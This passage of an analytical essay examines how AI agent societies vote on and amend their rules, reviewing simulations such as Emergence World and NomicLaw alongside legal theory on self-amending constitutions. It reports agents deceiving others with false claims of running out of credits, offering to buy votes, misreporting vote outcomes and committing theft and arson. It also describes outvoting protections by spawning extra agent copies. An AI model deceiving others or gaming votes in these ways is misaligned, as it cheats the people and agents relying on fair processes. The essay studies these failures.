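3. Show a language model the rules, the score, the productivity and the conflict rate, and ask it for a better version.
4. Keep good versions that differ in complexity. Three populations of ten constitutions develop separately, and every five rounds each passes its best two to the next.
5. Stop after 30 rounds and take the constitution with the highest score.

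One search takes about 180 games and costs $50 to $100.

The winning constitution scored 0.556 out of a possible 0.6. Rules that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote in one attempt scored 0.332, three rules telling agents to be helpful, harmless and honest scored 0.249, and the starting rules scored zero.

The largest gain in score during the search, from 0.254 to 0.517, came with a rule to go after whatever resource the team lacked most. A later rule to deliver any needed resource immediately raised the score to 0.577 in the two test games and nearly ended messaging. Agents with the three general principles spent 62 percent of their actions on messages and gifts, while those with the evolved rules spent less than 1 percent. Each agent had only one action per turn, so every message delayed the work. In the later study, agents could send a message and do something else in the same turn, so sending fewer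 messages should have mattered less.

Kumar and colleagues conclude that a single attempt by a capable model can't match the search. They describe Claude as knowing the objective, but in the prompt they print, they explain only how the game works, leave out the scoring formula and tell Claude that there is no explicit winner. Claude also couldn't test a draft. The result is good evidence for testing rules before using them, which self-governing agents could also do if they had a simulator.

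Searches can also get stuck. Three searches with a single population ended with best scores of 0.255, 0.364 and 0.536, and the lowest-scoring one had settled on rules that kept agents talking. Two searches with three populations reached 0.530 and 0.577.

The seven gridworld rules in the later comparison match these almost word for word, although that study describes its search as starting from a blank constitution. The two gridworld results may therefore depend on the same search and shouldn't count as independent successes.

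### Institutions chosen by the experimenters

An outside designer can also choose only the procedures and let the agents make the laws. In *Democracy-in-Silico*, Srinivasan and Patapati (2025) simulated a society of 17 agents, including four legislators, over ten sessions. They gave the agents traumatic pasts and hidden agendas, then put them through a budget crisis and a water shortage. The agents passed policies but did not choose the electoral system, the charter or the form of debate.

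The main measure is the Power-Preservation Index. A program searches speeches, bills and media reports for signs that agents want to keep power, such as calls to bypass the legislature or silence the opposition, and weights each by severity. A lower score is better. All three reported setups elected legislators by plurality:

| Setup | Index | Policies enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal charter, free debate | 1.85 | 2 |
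| Charter with explicit principles, free debate | 0.92 | 6 |
| Charter with explicit principles, AI mediator | 0.45 | 9 |

The index measures what agents say, and the stronger charter puts principles such as minority participation and public welfare into their instructions. Agents may therefore have learned to sound more public-spirited without becoming less interested in power. The number of policies is also hard to interpret because the minimal charter includes a random chance that a bill fails despite majority support.

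The reported results don't include a minimal charter with a mediator, so they can't show whether mediation works without the principles. Srinivasan and Patapati report averages over several runs, but the published configuration lists only one run for each setup. The study may show that procedures matter, but no group in it chose its own institutions, so it can't show who should choose the procedures.

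### A legislator that learns from lawsuits

Self-government and outside design can overlap. In *Law in Silico* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a specialized legislator writes the rules using complaints from the agents who must follow them. The simulation has a company seeking profit and three workers seeking good pay, safety and reasonable hours. Workers can sue, but a judge can punish the company only under an existing law. Each month the legislator reads a summary of the lawsuits, looks for loopholes and weak penalties, and can create, change or repeal laws.

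Over six four-month runs per setting, the workers' average welfare was 58.75 without law, 67.52 when the legislator began with no laws, and 74.72 when the legislator began with basic labor laws and could change them. The company kept looking for gaps in the laws. In one case it paid 29.5 an hour when the legal minimum was 30, then went back to paying the minimum after the workers sued.

The starting laws set minimums for pay and safety spending and required extra pay for overtime. The welfare index counts pay, safety spending, hours and cash, so these laws raised some of its components almost directly. The experiment also had no condition in which the starting laws stayed fixed, so nobody can tell how much the later changes added.

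The arrangement also depends on an honest legislator. In a version that started without laws, Wang and colleagues gave each ruling or legislative change that favored workers a 70 percent chance of being reversed. Workers then filed about half as many lawsuits, and the company filed about five times as many.

### What a hybrid would have to show

Niranjani and colleagues suggest evolving a constitution first and letting agents amend it later. A test would have to compare this hybrid with fixed evolved rules, self-written rules, and evolved rules that the designer updates by searching again. The last comparison matters because nobody had updated the evolved rules when they failed at a multiplier of 0.75, and a designer who noticed the change could have run a new search.

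The incentives should also change during a game. A good hybrid would keep the rule to contribute everything while it is beneficial and repeal it soon after it stops being beneficial. If agents vote every ten rounds, a group that needs two votes to react could waste half of a 40-round game.

The agents would also have to keep penalties that work. Rehm's agents wrote laws to remove members but voted down nearly all of those laws, and voters might repeal an evolved penalty just as readily. Both sides would need the same means of enforcement, or the test would again compare rules that agents can carry out with rules that need an enforcer.

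Finally, the agents would need to know something the designer doesn't. In the public goods game, all six players faced the same payoffs and the search program had the exact formula, so local knowledge could hardly help. The computing market would allow a better test. A designer could use last year's records to tune the cap on morning hours, and Dana's agent could then propose an exemption for anyone who moves work to the afternoon. If the amended rule shortened waits more than the rule from the designer's next search, that would be evidence that the people bound by a rule know something useful about it.

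## Agreement and dissent in simulated agent societies

Dana's agent can use what it knows about afternoon jobs to improve a rule only if it is willing to vote against the others. In one simulated town, agents approved almost everything that came to a vote. They may have weighed each proposal and reached the same conclusion, or followed whoever spoke first, as Kaesberg's agents seemed to do when they saw the group's discussion. They may not have cared about the outcome. They may also share a model that gives them all the same answer, right or wrong, as the measured correlations between models' errors suggest.

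More than one explanation can apply at once, but a community could test for each:

| Explanation | What a test would find |
|---|---|
| Shared judgment | The agents reject a proposal with a planted flaw |
| Deference | Approval falls when ballots are secret and proposals carry no names |
| Indifference | The agents approve a proposal and also its opposite |
| Similar voters | Approval falls when agents on other models replace some of them |

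### Five towns with the same constitution

In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) ran five simulated towns for up to 15 days each. Every town started with ten agents in the same roles and a constitution of five articles. Four towns each ran on a different model, and the fifth mixed all four.

The agents need energy to survive and pay for it with credits, which they earn when other agents vote to reward their work. They can also steal, fight and burn buildings, although the rules forbid it. Any agent at the town hall can propose a law, which passes with the support of 70 percent of all agents. The proposer is counted as a yes vote, so a law in a full town needs six more. An administrator program carries out some decisions, such as removing a resident, but a new article of the constitution is only text that agents can ignore.

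| Town | Votes cast | Share in favor | Articles added | Survivors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 332, on 58 proposals | 98% | 32 | 10 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | A moderate number | Between 55% and 85% | 12 | 10 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | Few | High | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | None | None | 0 | 0 |
| Mixed | The most | Close to 55% | 15 | 3 |

Emergence AI, which built the platform, gives a slightly different account on its website. In *Emergence World*, the Claude town has the highest participation, and Grok's approval rate is between 55 and 85 percent.

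### What the 98 percent leaves out

The Claude town's approval rate is surprising because the agents had instructions to weigh pros and cons and not to vote for everything. Emergence AI describes a "rubber-stamp dynamic", but the approval rate covers only votes cast. Nine agents besides the proposer could vote on each of the 58 proposals, for a possible total of 522 votes. They cast 332, or 5.7 per proposal, just under the six needed to pass one. The example laws that Akkil and colleagues list each passed with exactly six.

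Voting seems to have stopped once a law had enough support, so the record may omit opponents who had not yet voted. With proposers counted as supporters, true support could range from 66 percent, if every missing vote was a no, to 99 percent, if every one was a yes. It was probably near the top of that range, because if three agents had opposed every law and everyone had voted in random order, the record would contain about 150 noes instead of about seven.

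Indifference may explain some of this agreement, since opposing a law that nothing enforces brings little benefit. On the first day alone, the agents passed twelve measures, including a tax on inactivity and a requirement that research claims be testable. The agents also had a reason to support each other's proposals, because passing a measure raised the proposer's "influence", one of the needs that agents had to keep up.

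### Testing the healthy band

Akkil and colleagues consider an approval rate between 55 and 85 percent healthy. They interpret a lower rate as gridlock and a higher one as rubber-stamping, but they give no evidence for these limits. The rate pools the votes on all proposals, so it depends heavily on how many proposals fail.

If a full town stops voting as soon as the result is certain, a law passes with six recorded yes votes and at most three no votes, or fails with four no votes and at most five yes votes.

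| What happens in the town | Share in favor | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Every law passes by 6 to 3 | 67% | Healthy |
| Half pass by 6 to 0, half fail by 0 to 4 | 60% | Healthy |
| Three in ten pass by 6 to 0, the rest fail by 0 to 4 | 39% | Gridlock |
| Agents revise every draft until all accept it, and all pass by 6 to 0 | 100% | Rubber stamp |

A town can therefore look healthy even if its voters never disagree about a proposal, and gridlocked if it correctly rejects seven bad proposals out of ten. The band is also a poor measure of how well a town works. Gemini's town was inside it and recorded 683 crimes, while Claude's was outside it and recorded none. It would be more informative to measure how often agents split over the same proposal and whether they reject flawed ones.

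### Vote-buying and false claims

Akkil and colleagues also looked for misconduct that the platform doesn't treat as a crime. A language model flagged suspicious actions, and the researchers checked them against voting and credit records. Agents in the Grok town made about 25 offers to buy votes, but the researchers could confirm only two deals across all five towns. In one, two Grok agents traded votes. In the other, an agent in the mixed town received credits for its vote and sent them back.

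Agents in the Claude town almost never voted against each other, but the town had 18 confirmed deceptions, compared with 12 in the mixed town, five in Gemini's and four in Grok's. Almost all of the 18 were false claims to have run out of credits, which agents made to get credits from others. A claim sent to five agents counts five times, so the count overstates the number of separate incidents. Still, the agents were competing over money, so their agreement at the town hall doesn't show that their interests coincided.

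In the mixed town, agents also made false claims about vote results. One announced that an article was in force although the town had rejected it, and another said, 37 hours after a proposal failed, that it had passed.

### The same model in different company

The mixed town's low approval rate suggests that similarity among the agents explains part of the Claude town's agreement. But the mixed town had repeated arson and seven deaths, which would give any group more to argue about. The breakdown by model covers violations rather than votes, so it doesn't show whether Claude agents dissented more when they lived with agents running on other models.

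| Model | Violations as a share of actions, own town | Mixed town |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 5.3% | 4.2% |
| Grok | 4.6% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Claude | 0% | 0.04% |

Akkil and colleagues conclude that an agent's behavior depends partly on the norms around it. The Claude figure is weak evidence for this because it comes from three acts by one agent, Kade, who threatened and twice robbed a Gemini agent named Flora after Flora burned Kade's home. That looks more like retaliation than a change of norms. Grok's decline is much larger, but the comparison covers different sets of roles. In the mixed town, only three agents ran on Grok, and the agent whose role was to "manufacture productive conflict" ran on Gemini.

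The mixed town voted to remove Flora and another Gemini agent, Mira. According to Huxiu's *AI替主人社交一个月，当了147次红娘* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology news site, the two had declared each other romantic partners. Flora voted no, but Mira cast the deciding yes, and the proposal passed four to one. In its diary, Mira called this "the only remaining act of agency that preserves coherence". In Rehm's ballot tests, agents usually refused to approve their own removal unless a note about duty encouraged them to. A single ballot isn't enough to tell whether Mira thought the removal was right or gave in to the others.

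All these figures come from one representative run per town. Akkil and colleagues say the general pattern held when they repeated the runs, though the numbers varied. They work for the company that built the platform, and they labeled each town's outcome themselves. They also used cheaper models rather than each developer's best. The results are therefore better evidence about these five towns than about the models in general.

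### When copies vote for themselves

Copies of a model can look much less agreeable when they have to choose among competing proposals. In *NomicLaw*, Hota and Jokinen (2025) had ten open-weight models write laws for four dilemmas about AI, such as a collision involving a self-driving car. The setup borrows from Nomic, a game in which players change the rules. In each of five rounds, every agent proposed a law, argued for it and voted for one proposal, which could be its own. A winning proposal earned its author ten points. If no proposal won, every agent got five. Some groups had five copies of one model, and others had ten different models.

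| Measure | Five copies | Random votes, five agents | Ten models | Random votes, ten agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returned a vote to an earlier supporter | 45% | 20% | 16% | 10% |
| Changed their vote between rounds | 43% | 80% | 72% | 90% |
| Joined or left the winning side between rounds | 36% | | 39% | |

The random-vote figures are not from the paper, but they show that group size explains some of the differences. Group size also fully explains the reported finding that copies formed a denser network of votes, with 25 percent of possible links between agents compared with 11 percent in mixed groups. Five agents with one vote each can make five of 20 possible links, and ten agents can make ten of 90.

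Self-voting is harder to attribute to group size. In groups running a single model, Llama 2 agents voted for their own proposals 87 percent of the time and Qwen3 agents 74 percent, compared with the 20 percent expected from random voting. In mixed groups, self-voting rates ranged from 3 percent for Gemma 3 to 44 percent for Llama 3.

Hota and Jokinen conclude that diversity makes agents less likely to vote for themselves, but the scoring may explain much of the difference between groups of copies and diverse groups. If all five copies vote for themselves, they tie and get five points each, or 25 in total. If there is a clear winner, it gets ten points and the rest get nothing. An agent that breaks the tie by voting for another agent gives that agent ten points and loses its own five, so copies that reason alike may easily settle on voting for themselves.

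A self-vote doesn't have to express disagreement, since five copies that write nearly the same law can each vote for their own version without objecting to the others. The copies' arguments were more uniform, with fairness often the main theme in over 70 percent of proposals, compared with roughly 40 to 60 percent in mixed groups, but Hota and Jokinen didn't measure how much the proposed laws differed.

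Coalitions were about equally stable in both kinds of group. After joining the winning side, agents stayed on it in 53 percent of the remaining rounds in single-model groups and 55 percent in mixed groups. The study ran each single-model group only once per dilemma, so only the mixed groups, with 24 games, allow statistical tests. Some models in the mixed groups were clearly more persuasive than others. DeepSeek-R1 won 21 of 120 rounds, while Llama 3, which voted for itself most often, won only one.

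### Three agents against a tax

An earlier experiment, *Project Sid* (2024), tested persuasion more directly. The AI company Altera put 25 voter agents in the video game Minecraft under a law that required them to pay 20 percent of their goods in tax. Three more agents, the influencers, argued either for or against taxes. The voters and influencers commented on the law, and a manager agent turned their comments into amendments. The voters then voted on the amendments, and the new law took effect halfway through the 20-minute game.

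Before the vote, agents paid about 20 percent in tax whichever side the influencers took. The amendments then followed the influencers' views. In one run with anti-tax influencers, the town cut the rate to between 5 and 10 percent, and payments fell to 9 percent. When the researchers kept the law fixed, payments didn't change. The influencers therefore seem to have changed what agents paid mainly through their effect on the law.

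This suggests that a small group can sway a much larger electorate, although each condition had only four runs. Every run had three influencers who all took the same side, so the experiment doesn't show how the agents would have voted without influencers or after hearing both sides. The influencers' comments also went into the amendments, so the influencers had some control over the agenda in addition to being able to persuade voters.

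Agents may also defer to another agent that hasn't tried to persuade them. Y Combinator's *Agents in Games* (2026) describes 50 GPT-6.1 Sol agents that spent three hours in Minecraft with the goal of building a thriving civilization. They created written rules, permits and a rationing system, but the account mentions no vote. Ada, the agent listed first in the directory, became the leader, and others asked it for approval. If the computing market's directory always listed Ana's agents first, they might gain influence in the same way, so the market should shuffle the list.

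### Rules on open platforms

Agents in a simulation may behave as they think the researchers expect. Huxiu reports that in a September 2026 review of 576 AI social simulations, models correctly guessed a study's purpose in 65.2 percent of tests. About half of the prompts contained restrictions that could influence or determine the result. When the reviewers fixed such problems and reran five well-known experiments, the group behavior often disappeared or reversed.

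Open platforms avoid some of these problems, but much of their rule-making is informal. In *MoltNet*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) followed 148,000 agents on Moltbook for a month. The agents responded strongly to social rewards, adopted the norms of particular communities and enforced them on others. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) lists upvotes, downvotes and reputation scores among the platform's features, but no procedure for passing a rule.

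Upvotes are a poor substitute for a vote on a norm because an agent that dislikes the norm may never see the post that promotes it. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) cites a finding that a tenth of Moltbook's posts received 96.64 percent of all upvotes, so most posts got almost none.

In June 2026, 239 residents of a temporary community in California each brought an agent to a four-week experiment. According to Huxiu, the agents wrote 469 public forum posts and drafted a charter for themselves, which they kept revising. The article doesn't mention a vote on the charter. When an agent called PoolParty suggested packaging forum discussions and distributing them for profit, others objected that this would turn the community's conversations into a business, and the argument went on for several rounds. In another thread, two agents seemed to be discussing a plan for working together, but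 both replies came from the same account, so anyone measuring support by counting names would have counted one participant twice.

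## Rules that govern their own change

Agents that keep revising a charter need an amendment rule, which sets who may propose a change, how much support it needs and when it takes effect. Akkil and colleagues put this rule in the first article of each simulated town's constitution, so a 70 percent vote can change any article, including the one that sets the 70 percent threshold.

It is not obvious that a rule can lawfully govern its own change. Suber explains in *The Dilemma*, a chapter of a book on self-amendment, that every theory of legal change has to deal with the rules that authorize change. If such a rule can't apply to itself, either it can never change or a higher rule must govern it, which raises the same question about the higher rule. If it can apply to itself, the result looks like a contradiction.

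### Ross's argument

The Danish legal philosopher Alf Ross made the best-known case for a contradiction. Suppose the computing market can change its rules with seven votes of ten, and exactly seven agents vote to require eight votes from now on. Adapted from the version in Ratti's *Three Kinds of Logical Indeterminacy in the Law* (2019), the argument runs:

1. The rules may be changed with at least seven votes, and in no other way.
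2. Seven agents have voted for a new amendment rule, under which the rules may be changed with at least eight votes, and in no other way.
3. Therefore the new rule is valid, and the rules may be changed with at least eight votes, and in no other way.

The conclusion forbids a change with seven votes, but the first premise allows one. A valid deduction from consistent premises can't contradict any of them. Ross held that a new law is valid only if it follows logically from a law that is already valid, so he concluded that the eight-vote rule can't get its authority from the seven-vote rule.

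Ross knew that countries do change their amendment rules. He explained this with an unwritten higher rule: obey the current amendment rule until it names a successor, then obey the successor. Suber (1990), in *The Paradox of Self-Amendment in American Constitutional Law*, objects that nobody enacted this unwritten rule, yet it could never change, because no higher rule exists to amend it and it can't amend itself.

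Ross also thought a rule that refers to itself is meaningless, because anyone who tries to work out what it refers to only finds the same reference again. The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart replied that a clause covering a whole constitution, including the clause itself, has plenty of other content to give it meaning. Suber's *Self-Application* sides with Hart and adds that if self-reference made an amendment rule meaningless, the rule couldn't authorize ordinary amendments either.

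### Old and new rules at different times

Most of Ross's critics answer that the two rules don't contradict each other because they are never in force together. The market required seven votes until the count and eight afterward. The Argentine legal philosopher Eugenio Bulygin argued more precisely that the old rule belongs to one constitution and the new rule to the next, so "the constitution" refers to different things in the premise and the conclusion.

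Ratti objects that this assumes the new rule has replaced the old one, which is what the argument was supposed to establish. Otherwise, both rules would be part of the later constitution and would conflict. But a drafter can prevent the conflict by explicitly repealing the old rule, or the legal system can have a general principle that later rules override earlier ones.

Ross's better answer was that putting the rules at different times removes the conflict but makes the eight-vote rule depend on a rule that is no longer in force. The time-based reply therefore works only if a law can stay valid after the law that authorized it is gone. Suber gives the example of a court set up under a statute. If the legislature repeals the statute, the court might lose its jurisdiction or keep it, and real legal systems seem to contain both kinds of case. Ross ruled out cases where the authority survives,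 because you can't drop a premise halfway through a deduction and keep the conclusion.

That may only show that deduction that ignores time is a poor model of legal change. *Modelling Fundamental Legal Change* (2015) argues that self-reference looks paradoxical here because basic logic can't represent it, while in legal practice it reflects the passage of time. *Open Questions about Time and Self-reference in Living Systems* (Abramsky, Banzhaf and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar point about organisms and societies that change their own rules. Computer programs make such changes all the time without contradiction, for example when an instruction changes a stored number from seven to eight.

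### Acceptance instead of deduction

Hart used the time-based reply too, but his theory of law offers a more radical one. In his view, a legal system rests on a "rule of recognition", the standard by which officials identify what counts as law. This rule exists because officials and the public accept it in practice, not because it follows from an earlier law.

Suber extends this from the one basic rule to all rules. If people follow the new amendment rule and courts apply it, it is law, whether or not anyone can deduce it from the old one. Suber thinks the contradiction is probably real but that law can tolerate it. In the United States, 47 of the 50 states have used an amendment clause to change that same clause, and Suber found no court case challenging this as contradictory. The theory that every law needs an earlier law to authorize it also implies, absurdly, that no legal system could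 ever have started.

This evidence shows that self-amendment is lawful by the standards lawyers use. But acceptance doesn't help much in deciding whether a rule is valid while people still disagree about it. If Ben and Chen reject the market's new eight-vote rule and Ana and Dana follow it, the rule's validity depends on who gives in, which is the kind of contest a written amendment rule is supposed to prevent.

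Suber also describes a way to avoid self-amendment, the see-saw method, in which a community with two amendment procedures uses each to change the other. In the market, for example, the agents could vote to change the principals' voting procedure, and the principals could vote to change the agents' procedure. However, few real constitutions have had their amendment rules changed this way.

### Nomic, a game of changing the rules

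Suber invented Nomic, the game behind the NomicLaw experiment, to illustrate these problems. Douglas Hofstadter introduced it to a wide audience in *Scientific American* in 1982, and the rules appear in Suber's book *The Paradox of Self-Amendment* (1990). On each turn, a player proposes a rule change, everyone votes on it, and the player then throws a die and scores the number shown. The first player to reach 100 points wins, though players can change this rule too.

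The game starts with 16 immutable rules and 13 mutable ones, and an immutable rule prevails over a mutable rule that conflicts with it. The players can still change an immutable rule, but they must first make it mutable by a unanimous vote and then amend or repeal it in a later turn. Ordinary changes also need unanimity at first, but after two full rounds a simple majority is enough unless the players have amended that requirement.

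One immutable rule explicitly allows changes that amend or repeal their own authority, so the game simply assumes that Ross was wrong. Another is a safeguard under which rule changes must never become completely impossible. Three lawful moves can still lock the game:

1. A player proposes making the safeguard mutable, and everyone agrees.
2. The next player proposes repealing it, and the proposal passes.
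3. The next player proposes that a turn should consist only of throwing the die, and that passes too.

Players may change the rules only when a rule permits it, and no rule now gives anyone a chance to make a proposal. Even if all the players regret the third move, they have no lawful way to undo it and can only keep throwing the die until someone reaches 100. They could agree to ignore the rules and start making proposals again. Under Suber's theory of law, that agreement would be enough to make the proposals valid.

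In Nomic, if a move appears equally legal and illegal, or play becomes impossible, the first player who can't complete a turn wins. A player far behind on points therefore has a reason to create a paradox.

### When the rules are code

Ignoring a bad rule is harder when a program enforces it. Suppose the market's threshold is seven votes, and a proposal to lower it to six gets exactly six. A program that counts the votes before changing the threshold rejects the proposal, but one that changes the threshold first accepts it, because the proposal's own change is already in effect when the votes are counted.

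Nomic prevents this with a rule that no change takes effect before the end of the vote that adopts it. A program can do the same by storing the threshold and the voter roll when a vote opens and using the stored versions for the count. The market would also have to decide whether a new threshold applies to other votes that are already open. If it did, Ana could call a vote on changing the threshold just before a close decision on the cap.

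An amendment can also break the counting program. If a bug made the program reject every later proposal, the agents couldn't vote to fix it, and the market would be locked just like the game. In Ruan and Zhang's AgentCity, agents can't amend their own procedures because only humans can change them, but the humans still need a rule for making those changes.

### Rules that survive a vote under themselves

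A lawful amendment rule may still not last. Until 2000, California required a two-thirds vote to approve school bonds, but voters could change that requirement by a simple majority. That year they passed Proposition 39 with 53.4 percent of the vote, lowering the requirement to 55 percent. Barberà and Jackson (2004) use this example in *Choosing How to Choose* to introduce self-stable voting rules, which no alternative can defeat in a vote held under the rule itself.

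In their model, *n* voters decide between the status quo and a change, and the change passes if at least *s* of them vote for it. Voters choose *s* before they know what later proposals will be about. Voter *i* knows only the probability pᵢ of wanting a given change, and these wishes are independent. Each voter wants to be on the winning side as often as possible, so the value of threshold *s* to voter *i* is

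Uᵢ(s) = pᵢ × P(at least s − 1 others want the change) + (1 − pᵢ) × P(at most s − 1 others want it)

The threshold *s* is self-stable if, for every alternative s′, fewer than *s* voters have Uᵢ(s′) > Uᵢ(s).

If five agents each have an even chance of wanting any change, a threshold of three gives each agent its way 69 percent of the time, compared with 62.5 percent for a threshold of two or four and 53 percent for one or five. If the threshold is four, all five agents vote to lower it to three, and none wants to change it again. Barberà and Jackson prove that when all voters have the same probability of wanting change and their number is odd, simple majority is the only self-stable rule. This holds even if every voter is very unlikely to want change, because whatever the split, each voter is more likely to be in the larger group and so wants that group to win.

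The result can fail when voters differ. In another of their examples, three agents want a given change with probability 1/2, a fourth with probability 3/8 and a fifth with probability 3/16. The formula gives these chances of getting one's way:

| Agent | Threshold 2 | Threshold 3 | Threshold 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | 68.0% | 67.8% | 57.0% |
| 4 | 60.5% | 71.7% | 68.4% |
| 5 | 46.5% | 71.7% | 82.4% |

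If the threshold is three, agents 1, 2 and 3 prefer two, and their three votes are enough to lower it. Agents 4 and 5 then prefer three, and their two votes are enough to raise it again. A threshold of four doesn't last because the first four agents prefer three. Everyone would vote to raise a threshold of one and to lower a threshold of five. No rule is self-stable, and the group could switch between two and three forever.

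In practice, the group might not lower the threshold. Agents 1, 2 and 3 would gain only 0.2 percentage points, so they would not do it if holding the vote took even a little effort. The cycle also depends on a threshold below a majority, which lets two of the five agents change the rules. Barberà and Jackson prove that a self-stable rule always exists if such thresholds are forbidden. Here the self-stable threshold would be three, because only agent 5 wants a higher one.

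Sometimes only a supermajority is self-stable. If six of ten voters want almost every change and the other four want almost none, the self-stable thresholds are seven and eight. At six, the larger group would have enough votes to lower the threshold further. The market could fit this case if Ana's six agents liked most changes and the other four agents disliked them. In the model, however, voters form their wishes independently, which six copies would hardly do.

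A community can also use a separate threshold for changing the voting rule. In the example with five agents, requiring three votes for ordinary decisions and four to change that number would be stable, because agents 1, 2 and 3 would be one vote short of changing it. Barberà and Jackson prove that some stable pair of thresholds always exists, though a given pair, such as one half and two thirds, may be unstable in some societies. Gafni (2025), in *Centralization and Stability in Formal Constitutions*, doubts that the separation protects much. A majority that controls budgets, appointments and emergency powers may be able to make the higher threshold meaningless without changing it.

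### Voting other voters out

Barberà and Jackson consider only rules that treat all voters alike. Gafni drops this restriction, partly with DAOs in mind, where one voting rule often governs everything, including its own replacement. Without the restriction, a majority can vote to exclude everyone else. Suppose the five agents with even chances use simple majority, and someone proposes that only agents 1, 2 and 3 should vote in future. Each of the three would get their way 75 percent of the time instead of 69 percent, so they vote for the proposal and it passes by three to two.

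Which rules are safe from replacement depends on what voters do when two rules are equally good for them. Gafni proves that if they may vote either way, only a dictatorship is safe. The proof assumes that voters are independent, have even chances and consider only the next rule. Agent 3 might vote against excluding agents 4 and 5 if it expected to be excluded next, and Gafni shows that such foresight can make other rules stable.

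The economist Semih Koray had reached a similarly bleak conclusion in 2000 with a different test. If voters know what each voting rule would choose, they can rank the rules by their results. A rule is self-selective if it wins when voters use it to choose among rules. Plurality voting fails this test in the earlier example of nine principals, where it chose the auction and instant runoff chose the cap. Five of the nine prefer the cap to the auction, so instant runoff wins a plurality vote between the two rules by five to four.

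According to Gafni's summary, Koray showed that with three or more options, among rules that treat the options alike and respect unanimous choices, only a dictatorship always chooses itself over other rules. Barberà and Jackson get more hopeful results, partly because their requirements are weaker. Their voters choose between only two options at a time, and the existing rule only has to avoid being voted out, rather than win a contest among all rules.

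### Deriving an amendment rule from axioms

These tests start from a rule that is already in place. A new community has to find its first rule, and if it tries to vote on one, it needs a rule for that vote. Abramowitz, Shapiro and Talmon (2020), in *In the Beginning there were n Agents*, try to stop this regress by having the members agree on principles, from which the rule then follows. Their "agents" can be any members of a self-governing group. The principles for the first rule are:

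- **Decisiveness.** The votes always lead to acceptance or rejection.
- **Monotonicity.** Extra support never turns acceptance into rejection.
- **Anonymity.** It doesn't matter who the supporters are.
- **Concordance.** Two proposals that no member could approve together can't both pass.
- **Minimality.** Among the rules that meet the other conditions, the group starts with the one that needs the fewest approvals.

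Decisiveness, monotonicity and anonymity together imply that a proposal passes once it has a certain number of approvals. Concordance requires that number to be more than half, since otherwise two halves of the group could pass incompatible proposals. Minimality then selects simple majority.

The last step is the easiest to dispute. Someone who fears being outvoted has little reason to accept minimality, and Abramowitz and colleagues acknowledge that a group could start from unanimity instead. The members may just move their disagreement from the voting rule to the principles.

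For changes to the threshold, they add a principle called posterior consistency, which requires an amendment to have enough support under both the old rule and the new one. Proposition 39 would have failed this test because its 53.4 percent support was below the 55 percent threshold it introduced. They also assume that each member has an ideal threshold and approves any change that moves the threshold toward that ideal without passing it. Raising the threshold then takes as many votes as the new rule requires, and lowering it takes as many as the current rule requires.

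Suppose two of five members want simple majority and three want unanimity. Without posterior consistency, the three could introduce unanimity with three votes, and any one of them could then block its repeal. Posterior consistency requires all five votes for the change, so the threshold stays at three.

The requirement for lowering a threshold matters as much as the threshold itself. *How to Amend a Constitution* (Abramowitz, Talmon and Shapiro, 2021) describes a group that needs two thirds for ordinary decisions but only a majority for amendments. Three fifths of the members could lower the two-thirds threshold to three fifths and then pass what they wanted.

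If several new thresholds have enough support, the group needs another principle to choose among them. Abramowitz and colleagues consider choosing the threshold that a majority likes best, and choosing the one closest to the current rule. They prove that a group starting from simple majority reaches the same threshold with either method, provided it repeats the second until no further change passes.

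The starting threshold can still affect where a group ends up. Suppose three of five members want a threshold of three and two want four. If the group starts at three, it stays there, because raising the threshold to four would take four votes. If it starts at unanimity, all five agree to lower the threshold to four, but the group stays there because only three want to go lower and that would take four votes.

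Abramowitz and colleagues point out that all of this assumes a fixed membership. If members can add copies of themselves to the voter roll, they may not need to amend the threshold.

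## Clauses that are hard or impossible to amend

A community that wants a rule to last can entrench it, which means making it harder to change than ordinary rules. It can even forbid anyone from ever changing the rule.

Hein writes in *Constitutional Entrenchment Clauses as Measures of Militant Democracy* that most clauses with this extra protection in national constitutions concern essentials such as democracy, human rights or the rule of law. The aim is to stop a majority from voting to abolish democracy. The owners of the computing market might want to protect something more modest, such as a guarantee that every principal gets at least 10 percent of the morning hours.

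### Six kinds of lock

International IDEA's *Constitutional Amendment Procedures* covers supermajorities, referendums, double decisions and the consent of regions. Constitutions can also impose waiting periods or declare a clause unamendable. Software can set limits that no vote can change.

| Lock | What it blocks | How people evade it |
|---|---|---|
| Higher threshold | Changes with narrow support | Add friendly voters |
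| Repeated votes | Changes that a brief majority wants | Hold the votes close together, with the same voters |
| Waiting period | Surprise changes | Shorten the rounds, or file proposals long before they are useful |
| Consent of a protected group | Changes that the group rejects | Change who belongs to the group |
| Declared unamendability | Every lawful change | Repeal the declaration first, reinterpret the rule or write a new constitution |
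| Limit in the software | Every action that the program refuses | Feed it false data, replace it or move to another system |

Israel's parliament can pass its Basic Laws, which serve as a constitution, by simple majority. But according to *The Landscape of Constitutional Amendments*, extending its own term takes 80 of its 120 members, so a narrow majority can't postpone the next election. Norway restricts amendments in several ways. As Ginsburg and Melton explain in *Norway's Enduring Constitution* (2014), a proposal has to come before one parliament, and two thirds of a parliament elected later must approve it. No amendment may contradict the constitution's principles or alter its "spirit".

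Requiring consent works well against copying if the rule names the people it protects. If cutting Dana's guaranteed hours requires Dana's agreement, Ana can't get around that by running a thousand more copies of her agent. But if the rule requires the agreement of most principals who run a single agent, Ana could set up three companies with one agent each and outvote Chen and Dana.

### A supermajority made of copies

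Suppose each instance has one vote and changing the guarantee takes 70 percent. Ana runs six of the ten instances, which isn't enough. She starts four more and now has ten votes of fourteen, or 71 percent. The 70 percent requirement didn't prevent this because it applies only to amendments, and starting an agent isn't an amendment.

In general, if *b* votes oppose a change and the threshold is a share *t* of all votes, the supporters need at least

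t × b / (1 − t)

votes. With the other three principals' four agents against her, Ana needs this many copies:

| Threshold | Votes Ana needs | Extra copies |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 10 of 14 | 4 |
| 80% | 16 of 20 | 10 |
| 90% | 36 of 40 | 30 |
| 99% | 396 of 400 | 390 |

A higher threshold makes the attack harder, but only unanimity rules it out. Unanimity would also let any single agent block every repair to the rules.

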